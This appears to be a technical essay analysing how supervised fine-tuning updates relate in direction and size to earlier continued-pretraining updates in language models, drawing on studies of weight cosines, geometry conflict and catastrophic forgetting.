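If the axis was the SFT increment, the correlation contains some information about where SFT changed the weights, but the sizes of the matrices account for much of the correlation. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) gives the dimensions of Qwen2.5-3B, including a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, each represented by 2,048 numbers. The last column below shows the norm of each component's change if every weight in the model moved by the same typical distance, scaled so that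 the embedding matrix is 100.

| Component | Number | Weights in each | Norm from size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix, under two names | 2 | 311 million | 100 |
| MLP matrices | 108 | 22.5 million | 27 |
| Query and output matrices (attention) | 72 | 4.2 million | 12 |
| Key and value matrices (attention) | 72 | 0.5 million | 4 |
| Biases and normalisation lists | 181 | 256 to 2,048 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

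This ranking already resembles the paper's account of where adaptation concentrates, with the embeddings first and the MLP matrices second. More than two-fifths of the 435 points are tiny lists of parameters that would be near zero on both axes regardless of the training data.

Equal movement is a simplification. Suppose the typical movement per weight varied randomly between components, by up to 50% either side of the average, and independently in the two stages. With matrices of these sizes, the norms would still typically correlate at about 0.88. If the movement varied by up to 20%, the correlation would be about 0.98. Roughly even movement is plausible because the standard optimisers for language models rescale each weight's step according to its recent gradients, which makes the distances that different weights move more similar.

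Matrix size alone would therefore produce almost enough agreement for a correlation of "about 1.0". Even if the correlation stayed high after correcting for size, it wouldn't be specific to Tibetan, because Borodin and colleagues found similar profiles after CPT on quite different kinds of text.

When two updates each change nearly the whole model, some overlap is almost inevitable, so the claim that they fall in the same places is also a modest one. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared checkpoints from before and after different kinds of training, and found that SFT left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards for a model's own outputs, changed far fewer weights, leaving 86% unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

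### Estimating the direction from the norm table

The norm table holds better evidence than the correlation, because it covers both increments and their sum. If the three means came from a single matrix, the law of cosines would give the angle between the increments:

cos θ ≈ (2.33² − 2.29² − 0.358²) / (2 × 2.29 × 0.358) ≈ 0.03

On this estimate, SFT extended the CPT update by about half a percent of its length (0.156 × 0.03), and the rest of the SFT change was orthogonal to it. The medians in the table give a cosine of about 0.02.

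If SFT had pushed every component further along its CPT direction, the mean cumulative norm would have been 2.29 + 0.358, or about 2.65. If SFT had moved every component straight back, the mean would have been about 1.93. If SFT had moved every component perpendicular to its CPT direction, the mean would have been at least 2.32, which is very close to the published figure of 2.33.

The estimate is imprecise because the means are rounded to three figures, which allows any cosine between about 0.006 and 0.063. Averaging across components also raises the estimate when the movement is perpendicular, as it did in the invented four-layer model. An estimate of 0.03 is therefore compatible with no alignment.

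The same average could also come from components that behaved differently. If SFT fully reinforced the CPT update in some components and moved directly against it in others, with 56% of the total SFT movement going into the reinforcement, the mean cumulative norm would again be 2.33. Such perfect alignment is very unlikely in matrices with millions of weights, but smaller positive and negative cosines could cancel in the same way.

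Nearly perpendicular weight changes can still be related. For random directions in a model with 3.09 billion weights, a typical cosine is about 0.00002, so a true value of 0.03 would be more than a thousand times the chance level. But we can't distinguish 0.03 from zero using the norm table.

The maxima, by contrast, give a cosine of about 0.3, which would be substantial reinforcement. This calculation assumes that all three maxima belong to the same component, probably the embedding matrix, which is the largest matrix and, according to Chen and colleagues, among the most changed. If the largest SFT increment was in another component, the embedding's own SFT increment was smaller than the figure used here, and its cosine was higher than 0.3. If the largest CPT and cumulative changes were in different components, the estimate is invalid.

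Reinforcement in the embeddings would make sense because both stages trained mostly on Tibetan, so both would keep adjusting the entries for the same tokens, probably for similar reasons. Large changes dominate a whole-model cosine, so it could well be higher than the 0.03 for a typical component.

The norm table only partly supports the phrase "consolidates rather than overwrites". It gives some evidence that SFT did not overwrite the CPT update, since wholesale reversal would have produced a visibly smaller cumulative change. It gives little evidence of consolidation outside the embeddings. In most components, the evidence fits an SFT update that left the CPT update alone. The cosine between the two updates for each matrix, with the shared embedding counted once, would settle the question.

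### Similar profiles without a CPT stage

If SFT changes the same parts of a model when no CPT came before it, its profile can't be a response to CPT. Several studies of ordinary fine-tuning are relevant here.

The largest study, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025), trained 1,070 models from twelve base models of roughly seven billion weights. It used ten English datasets covering general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. Most of the base models had no added CPT stage. On average, weight changes were larger towards the upper layers. This resembles the Tibetan study, where MLP changes were larger in the middle and later layers.

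Harada and colleagues correlated the amount of change at each depth with the gain in accuracy. The correlation peaked about 60% of the way up the model, not in the layers that changed most. The size of a layer's change is therefore a poor guide to where the useful learning took place, though this correlation doesn't prove that changes in the middle layers caused the gains.

Their collection also included a few models that had been through CPT in Chinese or Japanese, such as Chinese versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. Models from the same family responded similarly to the various SFT datasets, even when one of them had this extra training. This comparison used test scores, not weights, but it suggests that the effect of SFT depends heavily on the original model and that CPT may not change that effect much.

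Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar rise with depth in models that had no separate CPT stage. In the 13-billion-weight version of OLMo2, an open model, the change in the attention matrices was about 0.05 near the input and more than 0.10 in the last layer. Matrix size can't explain this rise, because attention matrices are the same size in every layer. They suggest the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens as it passes back through the model.

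Zhao and colleagues interpret their profile in almost the opposite way from Chen and colleagues. They describe the top layers, where the changes are largest, as the main place where new information overwrites old, and the middle layers as combining the two. Chen and colleagues interpret a matching pattern of large changes as consolidation, so the norms alone don't establish which occurred.

Besides measuring norms, Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models. On MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers in OLMo2-13B lowered accuracy by 0.001 and 0.002, respectively, while replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences are too small to support much of a conclusion. Restricting training to part of the model gave a stronger result. In OLMo2-7B, training only an upper-middle block gave 37.5% on a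 set of school mathematics problems, against 28% when the same method spread its changes over every layer. This shows that the middle layers are a good place to learn the task, but not that changes in the top layers erase what was there.

MLP matrices can also change more than attention matrices without CPT in a new language. Zhang and colleagues found this in most of the emotion-recognition models they examined. The difference remained when they used per-weight statistics, so matrix size doesn't fully explain it.

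*Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models after post-training (SFT and the stages that follow it), with feed-forward changes consistently larger than attention changes. It also compares the directions of the changes, which makes it a useful check on the Tibetan study. The change that produced Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a cosine close to zero with the change that produced a reasoning model DeepSeek trained from the same base. Updates that shared much of their training data, such as those that produced the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, had noticeably similar directions. Two updates can therefore be largest in the same kinds of matrix and still point in unrelated directions.

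None of these comparisons covers the embedding matrix properly. Zhao and colleagues measured only attention matrices, and Zhang and colleagues looked at the seven large matrices within each layer. The concentration of change in the Tibetan model's embeddings could be a real effect of learning a new script. To show that, the norm of the embedding change would have to be more than about 3.7 times that of an MLP matrix, which is the ratio that size alone predicts.

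### Abilities the study didn't test

Every reported test involved predicting Tibetan text or translating into Tibetan, and the SFT data was also mostly Tibetan. More training on Tibetan would be expected to lower Tibetan perplexity even if there were no special relationship between SFT and CPT. A harder test would be to run SFT on Chinese or English instructions alone and then check whether the model could still predict Tibetan.

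The study didn't test whether the model still did as well as the original Qwen in English or at answering questions in Chinese. That test would have been useful because the CPT text was entirely Tibetan. When Elhady and colleagues left English out of CPT, the weights moved seven times as far from the base model as they did with English included by the hundredth training step, and fifteen times as far by the thousandth. The model trained without English also lost its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, and the Tibetan model may have had a similar loss during CPT. If it did, the Chinese examples that made up 20% of the SFT data might have repaired some of the loss or none of it, and we can't tell which from the perplexities or the norms.

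## Directions of successive updates and their relation to forgetting

Chen and colleagues published only the sizes of their weight changes, so the angle between them can only be estimated. Several studies from 2026 measured directions outright, some in models that went through many training stages. Those were post-training stages, mostly SFT and reinforcement learning (RL), so none of the sequences is CPT followed by SFT. The studies still show what the cosines between updates look like over a real training sequence, and how closely an update's direction is related to forgetting.

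### Four skills in sequence

For *ACLArena*, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on four skills in a fixed order: mathematics, answering questions with a search engine, e-commerce customer service, and following precise instructions. The maths and instruction stages used RL alone. The search and e-commerce stages began with SFT, because the base model couldn't call the tools, before switching to RL.

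The table compares the cumulative changes from the base model, along with two test scores. AIME is a mathematics competition, and Natural Questions is a set of factual questions whose answers the model could look up.

| Last stage completed | Cosine with the change after maths | Cosine with the change after search | AIME 2026 score | Natural Questions score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 6.46 | 13.3 |
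| Maths | 1 | 0.22 | 25.83 | 22.0 |
| Search | 0.22 | 1 | 23.33 | 45.2 |
| E-commerce | 0.08 | 0.57 | 6.04 | 14.6 |
| Instruction following | 0.08 | 0.57 | 10.21 | 33.5 |

Each of these changes includes the one before it, so the cosine of 0.98 between the last two shows only that the instruction stage added little to an already large change.

Changes in the cosines don't match changes in the scores. Search training lowered the maths cosine from 1 to 0.22, but the AIME score fell only from 25.83 to 23.33. E-commerce training lowered the cosine much less, from 0.22 to 0.08, but the score fell much further, to slightly below the base model's. The instruction stage then left both cosines unchanged to two decimal places, while the AIME score partly recovered and the Natural Questions score more than doubled.

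### How much of the maths update was left

A cosine of 0.08 doesn't by itself show how much of the maths update was left, because that also depends on how far the model moved afterwards. The share of an early increment d₁ that remains in a later cumulative change c is

1 + a = cos(d₁, c) × ‖c‖ / ‖d₁‖

For example, if the cumulative change after e-commerce was four times as long as the maths change, about a third of the maths update was left.

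Wang and colleagues report that SFT typically changed the weights 3 to 7 times as much as RL did. A rough estimate can assume that both SFT steps fell in that range, that the RL steps were all about the same size, and that the steps were roughly perpendicular to one another. The cumulative change after e-commerce would then be 4.6 to 10 times as long as the maths change, and 37% to 80% of the maths update would remain, which is far from complete removal.

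Later training may also have reversed part of the maths update, judging by the published cosines. If every stage had moved the weights perpendicular to all earlier stages, each cosine would equal the ratio of the two changes' lengths, and these ratios would multiply. The cosine between the changes after maths and after e-commerce would then be 0.22 × 0.57, or about 0.125. The actual value was 0.08, and rounding can't explain a gap that large.

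If e-commerce training moved the weights slightly against the maths update, that would account for it. All the published figures would fit if the e-commerce increment was perpendicular to the search increment and had a cosine of about −0.06 with the maths update. E-commerce training would then have undone about 37% of the maths update. The share would be this large despite the small cosine because the e-commerce increment would be more than six times as long as the maths one.

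E-commerce training may instead have left the maths update unchanged and partly reinforced the search update. That would require a cosine of about 0.25 between the search and e-commerce increments. The paper reports a similarity of only 0.05 between unrelated SFT tasks, so partial reversal seems more likely. The length of each increment, which the cosines don't give, would settle the question.

The final AIME score is further evidence that e-commerce training didn't erase everything the model had learned from maths. Wang and colleagues also ran the instruction stage directly on the base model, and its AIME score fell from 6.46 to zero. The same stage at the end of the sequence raised the score from 6.04 to 10.21. The two models started this stage with almost the same score, so the one that had been through the sequence must have kept something useful that its AIME score didn't reflect. Some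 of it may have come from search training, which by itself raised the base model's AIME score to 9.79.

Some of the rise on Natural Questions from 14.6 to 33.5 was probably new improvement rather than recovery. Instruction training also raised the base model's score, from 13.3 to 26.4, although that model had no earlier search training.

### The SFT steps that the isolated increments leave out

The separate RL weight updates for the four skills had pairwise cosines of at most 0.004 in absolute value. If the updates were similar in length, each one extended or reversed any other by less than half a percent of its length.

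The isolated increments leave out the SFT steps in the search and e-commerce stages, which were the largest changes in the sequence. The increments therefore don't establish that the four skills occupied separate directions or that the forgetting had some other cause.

A test of the model's predictions suggests that those steps mattered most. Wang and colleagues took solutions the model wrote after maths training and fed the same text to every later checkpoint. At each position, they checked whether the checkpoint's most likely next token matched the maths model's. On AIME problems, the maths model had been noticeably uncertain at 4.8% of positions. The table shows how often later checkpoints matched it at those positions.

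| Checkpoint | Agreement at uncertain positions |
|---|---|
| After search SFT | 73.8% |
| After search RL | 73.8% |
| After e-commerce SFT | 67.2% |
| After e-commerce RL | 67.2% |
| After instruction RL | 66.8% |

Almost all of the change happened during SFT. The paper doesn't give AIME scores for the checkpoints between SFT and RL, so RL may have contributed to the collapse in some way that this test doesn't detect.

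At the other 95.2% of positions, agreement never fell below 99.6%. Over all positions, it was about 98.6% after search and 98.1% after e-commerce, while the AIME score fell from 23.33 to 6.04. A difference of half a percentage point can matter this much because a solution may run to thousands of tokens, and one badly chosen token can ruin it. The agreement test misses such failures because it returns the model to the original sequence after every token.

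### The same skill from nearly perpendicular updates

Two updates can teach a model the same skill while changing its weights in largely different directions, as in Hoy and colleagues' comparison of evolution strategies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RL method. Evolution strategies makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model at each step, scores them, and shifts the weights towards the alterations that scored best. GRPO samples several answers to each question and follows the gradient that makes the better ones more likely. Both methods started from the same model and neither update contains the other, so nesting doesn't affect the comparison.

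Accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, rose from 20.5% to 75.1% with evolution strategies and to 74.5% with GRPO. The two methods' weight updates were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001.

Evolution strategies moved the weights along the GRPO direction only about 0.9% as far as GRPO did, and about 2.5% as far after training on three more tasks. These figures are the cosine between the two updates multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. The lengths matter because the evolution-strategies update was 87 times as long as the GRPO update, so the cosine could have been low even if the longer update contained all of the shorter one.

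Hoy and colleagues explain the low cosine as a small task signal, similar in both methods, combined with a large random walk through directions that don't affect the task. The random walk predicts the growth in squared length to within 4% in two model families, but the shared signal is less convincing. If evolution strategies had found the same solution as GRPO and only added noise, the cosine would have been about 0.01, roughly 40 to 115 times the measured values. Either the two methods solved the tasks with mostly different changes, or most of the GRPO update was also incidental to the task.

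The two solutions are nevertheless connected. When Hoy and colleagues blended the two sets of weights in different proportions, the blended models scored about as well as the originals or better. Evidently, many weight settings solve these tasks, and different training methods reach different ones.

The effects on other abilities don't simply scale with the size of the update. After all four tasks, the evolution-strategies update was 94 times as long as the GRPO update. The model trained with evolution strategies had lost 3.7 points on MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, while the GRPO model had gained 0.8. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, the evolution-strategies model had gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model had lost 1.3.

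SFT could improve a model's Tibetan through weight changes nearly orthogonal to the CPT update. A near-zero cosine between the two updates would therefore not show that the two stages taught the model unrelated things.

### Geometry conflict, step by step

*ACLArena* follows one model through one order of tasks. A different team, also Wang and colleagues, examined many more training sequences for *Geometry Conflict*. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on 14 academic subjects in turn, with 1,000 examples per subject. They did this with four methods:

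- plain sequential SFT
- EWC, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks
- FOREVER, which replays old examples
- AIMMerging, which combines weight changes from different points in training

Their main measure, geometry conflict, compares how two weight changes use a layer's inputs. For each matrix, the calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply each change Δ by its own transpose to get C = ΔᵀΔ. This table records how strongly the change responds to each direction of input.
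2. Find the main right singular vectors of both changes and combine them into one shared set of axes.
3. Rewrite both tables in terms of those axes, which gives two smaller tables, A and B.
4. Compute the distance between A and B, and divide it by their combined size.

The distance in the last step is the squared Bures–Wasserstein distance:

d² = tr(A) + tr(B) − 2 tr((A^½ B A^½)^½)

Here tr(A) is the sum of table A's diagonal entries, and A^½ is the table that gives A when multiplied by itself. Geometry conflict is d² / (tr(A) + tr(B)), apart from small constants that keep the calculation stable. It runs from 0, when the two changes use the inputs in the same way and to the same extent, to 1, when they use entirely separate inputs.

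A small example shows what the number responds to. Suppose the first change adds 3 to the weight from input 1 to output 1, and adds 1 to the weight from input 2 to output 2. Here are some possible second changes:

| Second change | Geometry conflict with the first |
|---|---|
| The same again | 0 |
| The exact reverse (−3 and −1) | 0 |
| The same inputs and amounts, but with the outputs swapped | 0 |
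| The same direction, twice as large (6 and 2) | 0.2 |
| The same inputs, with the amounts exchanged (1 and 3) | 0.4 |
| Only a third input | 1 |

Geometry conflict can't detect one update undoing another. It multiplies each weight change by its own transpose, which removes the sign, so a complete reversal counts as perfectly compatible. The measure also leaves out which outputs a change affects. Because it depends on the size of each change, two changes in exactly the same direction can appear to conflict if one is much larger.

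### Correlations with forgetting

Wang and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop in each old subject's score from its previous best. They then calculated rank correlations, which show how consistently steps with a higher value of some measure also had more forgetting. Across 250 training steps, the correlations had these sizes:

- 0.48 for the norm of the latest update
- 0.30 for the average conflict between pairs of task updates
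- 0.59 for the mismatch between the task updates and the current state of the model, which already contains the effects of earlier training

They conclude that forgetting depends mainly on how well new updates fit the current model, and less on how far the weights move or how well two tasks match in isolation.

Those figures leave out the signs, which matter for the interpretation. The paper records forgetting as a negative number, so the table below reverses the signs to make a positive correlation mean more forgetting.

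| Training steps included | Update norm | Pairwise conflict | Mismatch with current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 billion weights | 0.31 | −0.54 | 0.16 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.47 | −0.47 | 0.47 |
| 4 billion | 0.37 | −0.28 | 0.67 |
| 8 billion | 0.55 | −0.19 | 0.69 |
| 14 billion | 0.55 | −0.29 | 0.86 |
| Plain sequential SFT | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| EWC | −0.35 | −0.51 | 0.42 |
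| FOREVER (replay) | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| AIMMerging | −0.33 | −0.22 | −0.01 |

Overall, steps with more pairwise conflict had less forgetting, the opposite of what the word "conflict" suggests. The 95% confidence interval for this correlation reaches zero, so there may be no relationship.

Mismatch with the current model predicted forgetting much better in the larger models and under plain sequential SFT. It was close to useless under replay and merging. Wang and colleagues suggest that those methods left too little variation in forgetting for any measure to explain. The breakdowns use only four runs for each model size and five for each method, and the intervals are wide. For the 14-billion-weight model, the correlation was 0.86, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.87.

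#### What subspace overlap added

Wang and colleagues also computed a subspace alignment ratio for 1,820 pairs of tasks to see whether updates that used the same input directions were easier to combine. The ratio had a correlation of 0.01 with the immediate change in an old subject's score, and geometry conflict had a correlation of 0.02. Both measures had an absolute correlation of 0.16 with the longer-term drop from the best score, and the signs imply slightly more forgetting where the updates overlapped more.

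The correlation between the two measures was 0.27 overall, but −0.36 under plain SFT and 0.78 in the largest model. Subspace overlap therefore gave information about the updates that the other measure didn't, but this hardly helped to predict which old subjects the model would do worse on.

The worst cases show why, because similar losses came from pairs of subjects that looked quite different on both measures. When the four-billion-weight model learned maths under EWC, its history score fell by 12.9 points, law by 9.7 and biology by 9.1. Their geometry conflict with maths was 0.125 for history, 0.054 for law and 0.823 for biology, and their overlap ratios were 0.60, 0.61 and 0.32 respectively.

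The average gradients for maths and these subjects pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosines between 0.42 and 0.58. Under the linear account of interference, a small step that improves maths should therefore have improved the other subjects too. One possible explanation is that averaging over a whole subject hides conflicts between the gradients for individual questions.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) offers some support for this. It trained models on questions they had answered wrongly, then retested them on questions they had answered correctly. Among the retested questions whose gradients opposed those of the training questions, forgetting occurred mainly in the third with the strongest opposition and much less in the third with the weakest. This pattern would not show up in subspace overlap or geometry conflict, because neither measure distinguishes a direction from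 its opposite.

#### Why the correlations don't establish a cause

The correlation between update norm and forgetting is 0.48 over all steps, but 0.23 under plain SFT, almost zero under replay, and negative under EWC and merging. Much of the overall correlation probably comes from differences between the methods. If one method makes larger updates and also forgets more for some other reason, pooling the runs will make update size look more important than it is.

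Mismatch with the current model holds up better as a predictor of forgetting within plain SFT, but the main comparison omits the norm of the merged change. An appendix to *Geometry Conflict* ranks all the predictors, and this norm comes first, at 0.64. The size of the merged change therefore predicted forgetting at least as well as its geometry did.

The two measures may partly reflect the same thing. As training continues, the accumulated change tends to grow while each new task's update stays about the same size. Geometry conflict is sensitive to differences in size, so it could rise even if every update pointed the same way. For example, if the accumulated change were five times as long as a new update in the same direction, the geometry conflict would be 0.62.

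Training time is another possible explanation, because forgetting measured from a subject's best previous score tends to grow as training goes on. This is partly because the best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. Any measure that rises steadily during training will therefore correlate with forgetting. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare updates of the same size, at the same point in training, that differ only in direction.

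Wang and colleagues tested an intervention, a merging method that applies a stronger correction in layers with high geometry conflict. It outperformed the other merging methods they tested on the 14 subjects by 0.3 to 1.6 points. But when they applied the full correction in every layer, regardless of conflict, accuracy in the smallest model fell only from 27.1% to about 26.7%. That small drop is weak evidence that the correction should depend on conflict. They describe conflict as an explanatory signal and don't claim that it is a necessary cause of forgetting.

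### Damage that a whole-model cosine could miss

Freezing part of a model during training gives better evidence of cause because it shows what happens when those weights can't change. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) did this in five settings, with models of up to 1.4 billion weights. It found that forgetting was concentrated in a small part of the output head, which has a row of weights for each token. The damage was in the rows for tokens that rarely appeared in the new data.

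Every training step lowers the probability of tokens that never appear in the new text. The gradients that do this are tiny, but Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales them into full-sized updates. Preventing this reduced forgetting by 39.4% to 67.9% across seven training configurations, without harming what the models learned from the new data.

A cosine computed over the whole model could easily miss such damage, because the affected rows are a small part of the weights. Even a separate cosine for the output head would mix them with rows for tokens common in the new data. Inspecting the rows after training may not be enough either, because editing them at that point reversed less than 5% of the forgetting.

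This mechanism could operate in either stage of language adaptation. During CPT on purely Tibetan text, almost every update to the rows for English words would push them downward. If developers then ran SFT only in English, the same could happen to the rows for tokens used in Tibetan. Chen and colleagues' SFT data was mostly Tibetan, which probably protected those rows.

### From post-training sequences to CPT and SFT

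The largest difference between these sequences and CPT followed by SFT is the relative size of the updates. In *ACLArena*, a small maths update was followed by much larger changes. In the Tibetan study, the average SFT increment was less than a sixth the size of the CPT update that preceded it. In a matrix with that ratio, SFT could reverse at most about 16% of the CPT update. SFT is therefore much less likely to erase a CPT update from the weights than e-commerce training was to erase the maths update.

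The maths model lost most of its gain on AIME although a substantial part of the maths update probably remained. A short SFT run could likewise damage an ability gained from CPT while leaving almost all of the CPT update in place.

The correlations from *Geometry Conflict* are harder to apply to CPT and SFT. All 14 of its tasks used similar amounts of similar training data, so their updates were probably closer in size than those of CPT and SFT. At the Tibetan ratio of update sizes, geometry conflict would be about 0.70 even if SFT moved in exactly the same direction as CPT, and it couldn't exceed 1, so most of the score would come from the difference in size.

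In *ACLArena*, Wang and colleagues ran SFT on a mixture of successful answers from all four skills, once from the base model and once from the model that had finished the whole training sequence. The two SFT updates had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with 0.05 for unrelated SFT tasks. The direction of the update therefore depended much more on the SFT data than on the model's earlier training.

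If SFT after CPT behaves the same way, the direction of its update will mostly reflect the SFT data, and any agreement with the CPT update may come from similarities between the two datasets. Developers could test this by running the same SFT on the base model and on the CPT model, then comparing the two weight changes. A high cosine would mean SFT makes much the same change whether or not CPT comes first. Studies that add and remove updates by hand report some cosines between CPT and instruction-tuning updates, but those don't show what SFT would have done without CPT.

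## Theory: when overlapping updates help and when they harm

Researchers disagree about whether overlap between two updates helps or harms. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainLoRA*, regard some overlap as useful because tasks often share knowledge. They imagine one task split into two training stages, where keeping the second update perpendicular to the first would make it avoid the directions the task needs. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, conclude that forgetting gets worse as two tasks become more aligned.

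Overlapping updates can help or harm, even in a model with a single layer. New training can change the old outputs only if its updates overlap with the earlier ones, and the new targets determine how those outputs change.

### The linear case

Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W. Put the inputs it receives on old data side by side as the columns of X₁. If SFT changes the matrix by ΔW₂, the old outputs change by

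ΔW₂·X₁

Gradient descent restricts what ΔW₂ can be. For one example with input x, the gradient of the loss is gxᵀ, where g records how the loss would respond to a small rise in each output. Training adds up many such terms, so

ΔW₂ = −η Σᵢ gᵢxᵢᵀ

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over every example at every step. The output for an old input x_old therefore changes by

ΔW₂·x_old = −η Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ · x_old)

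If every new input is perpendicular to the old one, all the brackets are zero and the old output stays the same, whatever the new targets are. If any new input overlaps with the old one, the old output can change, and g, which depends on the new targets, determines the direction.

For example, a model with two weights and one output might have weights w = (1, 0) after CPT, so the old input (1, 0) gives an output of 1. SFT adds one new input, (0.5, 0.866), which has length 1 and is at 60° to the old one. The model initially outputs 0.5 for it. Training until the model fits a new target y changes the weights by (y − 0.5) times the new input. Because the dot product of the two inputs is 0.5, the old output changes by 0.5 × (y − 0.5).

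| New target | Change to the weights | Change in the old output | Old output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.433) | +0.25 | 1.25 |
| −1 | (−0.75, −1.299) | −0.75 | 0.25 |

The updates for targets of 1 and −1 lie along the same line, so both have the same subspace overlap with the old input, cos² 60° = 0.25. But the update for a target of 1 raises the old output, while the update for a target of −1 removes three-quarters of it. If CPT had started from weights of zero, *a*, which measures reinforcement or reversal, would be 0.25 for the first update and −0.75 for the second.

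The rise of 0.25 isn't necessarily an improvement. It helps if the output is a score that should be as high as possible, but it's an error if the right answer was exactly 1. A standard approximation, which Jin, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use to explain forgetting, makes the same distinction for any model:

change in old loss ≈ ∇L₁ · d₂ + ½ d₂ᵀHd₂

Here ∇L₁ is the gradient of the old loss, d₂ is the SFT increment, and H (the Hessian) measures how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. If CPT had reached a minimum of its loss, the gradient would be zero, and any move along a curved direction would raise that loss, whether it extended or reversed the CPT update. If CPT stopped before reaching a minimum, extending its update could lower the loss further. This was probably the case for the Tibetan model, since its perplexity kept falling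 during SFT.

### Perpendicular updates that still interfere

Suppose a layer outputs scores for two possible next words, A and B, and both scores start at zero for some input. CPT raises the weight leading to A by 1, and SFT then raises the weight leading to B by 2. The two updates change different weights, so their cosine and *a* are both zero, and the whole CPT update is still there. But the model now scores A at 1 and B at 2, so it predicts B.

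The algebra shows how this can happen. Write the two updates as u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ, where the v's are input directions and the u's are output directions. Their dot product is

(u₁ · u₂)(v₁ · v₂)

and it is zero if either bracket is zero. Only perpendicular inputs, v₁ · v₂ = 0, protect the old output. With perpendicular outputs, the second update still responds to the old input and simply writes its result somewhere else.

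Yin and colleagues prove a version of this result for updates with many directions: the size of the dot product is at most the overlap between the two sets of input directions multiplied by a term that measures how much the outputs coincide. The dot product can therefore be small even when the input directions overlap, so the nearly perpendicular RL increments in *ACLArena* could still have interfered with one another.

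Multiplying the SFT increment, ΔW₂, by a layer's inputs avoids the ambiguity. Anyone with both checkpoints and a sample of the CPT text can run the text through the CPT model, record each layer's inputs, X₁, and compute ΔW₂·X₁. Unlike the cosine between increments, this product shows directly whether SFT changes a layer's output on Tibetan text.

### Theorems on similar tasks

Doan and colleagues extend the linear formula to a whole network by assuming that the network is extremely wide. During training, such a network behaves like a linear model whose inputs are φ(x), a list of how sensitive the output for x is to each weight. They assume that φ(x) stays the same throughout training, which is known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime.

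They define forgetting as the squared change in the model's predictions on old data. For a single new task, it depends mainly on the product of an overlap matrix, which captures the principal angles between the old and new φ's, and the residual, which is the gap between the new targets and what the model already predicts. If the residual is zero, the model has nothing to learn and forgets nothing, as in the first row of the worked example. The definition counts any change as forgetting, so a rise of 0.25 in the old output would count even if it were an improvement.

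Their warning about aligned tasks comes from an upper bound on this product. If the residual stays fixed, the bound rises as the tasks align. But the residual usually shrinks as the tasks become more alike, because the model can already do more of the new task.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, work out what happens when both factors vary. They study linear models that learn tasks one after another, under three conditions:

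- each task leaves many sets of weights that fit it perfectly
- at least one set of weights fits every task at once
- training on each task continues until the model fits it exactly, without access to the earlier data

Gradient descent then makes the smallest change that fits the new task, as in the worked example. A proof shows that a second task causes no forgetting, whatever the labels, only if every principal angle between the old and new inputs is 0° or 90°.

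For a single angle θ, the worst possible squared error on the old task after one pass is cos²θ × sin²θ. As the tasks align, the overlap, which gives the cosine term, grows, and the residual, which gives the sine term, shrinks. The table gives the error on a scale where a model that always answers zero scores at most 1, along with the result of alternating between the two tasks ten times.

| Angle between old and new inputs | Error after one pass | Error after ten rounds |
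|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 45° | 0.25 | below 0.001 |
| 80° | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

After a single pass through the tasks, as in CPT followed by SFT, forgetting is worst when the tasks are moderately similar. When training alternates between the tasks repeatedly, the remaining error is concentrated in nearly aligned tasks, because each round corrects so little of it. Evron and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Doan and colleagues to the latter's bound being loose.

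Requiring one set of weights to fit everything excludes the clearest kind of overwriting. If SFT used the same input as CPT but with a target of −1 instead of 1, the angle would be 0° and the new answer would completely replace the old one. Real data can conflict like this. In raw text, an exam question may be most likely to be followed by another question, whereas SFT trains the model to answer the first.

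### Intermediate similarity in image classifiers

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found the same pattern in neural networks that classify small photographs. They trained a network on one set of categories, then on those images blended with images from a different set, with the labels mixed in the same proportions. The network forgot most at intermediate proportions. Because images and labels changed together, the experiment can't separate the effect of overlapping inputs from that of conflicting targets.

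Two of their other experiments seemed to contradict each other. Networks that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object forgot less after training on other objects than after training on animals. But in networks that had first learned two animals and two objects together, later training on objects caused more forgetting of the object categories than of the animal ones.

They explain this by how the networks represented the images. Training only on objects doesn't push a network to represent animals differently, so later training on animals still overlaps with what it has learned. A network trained on both represents them more differently. In support of this, adding a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task, which made the network more likely to represent unfamiliar images differently, could reduce forgetting.

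How similar two training stages are, in the relevant sense, therefore depends on the model's internal states as well as on the data. The two stages of the Tibetan study shared a language and some sources, but we can't infer from this the angles between the inputs that each layer received.

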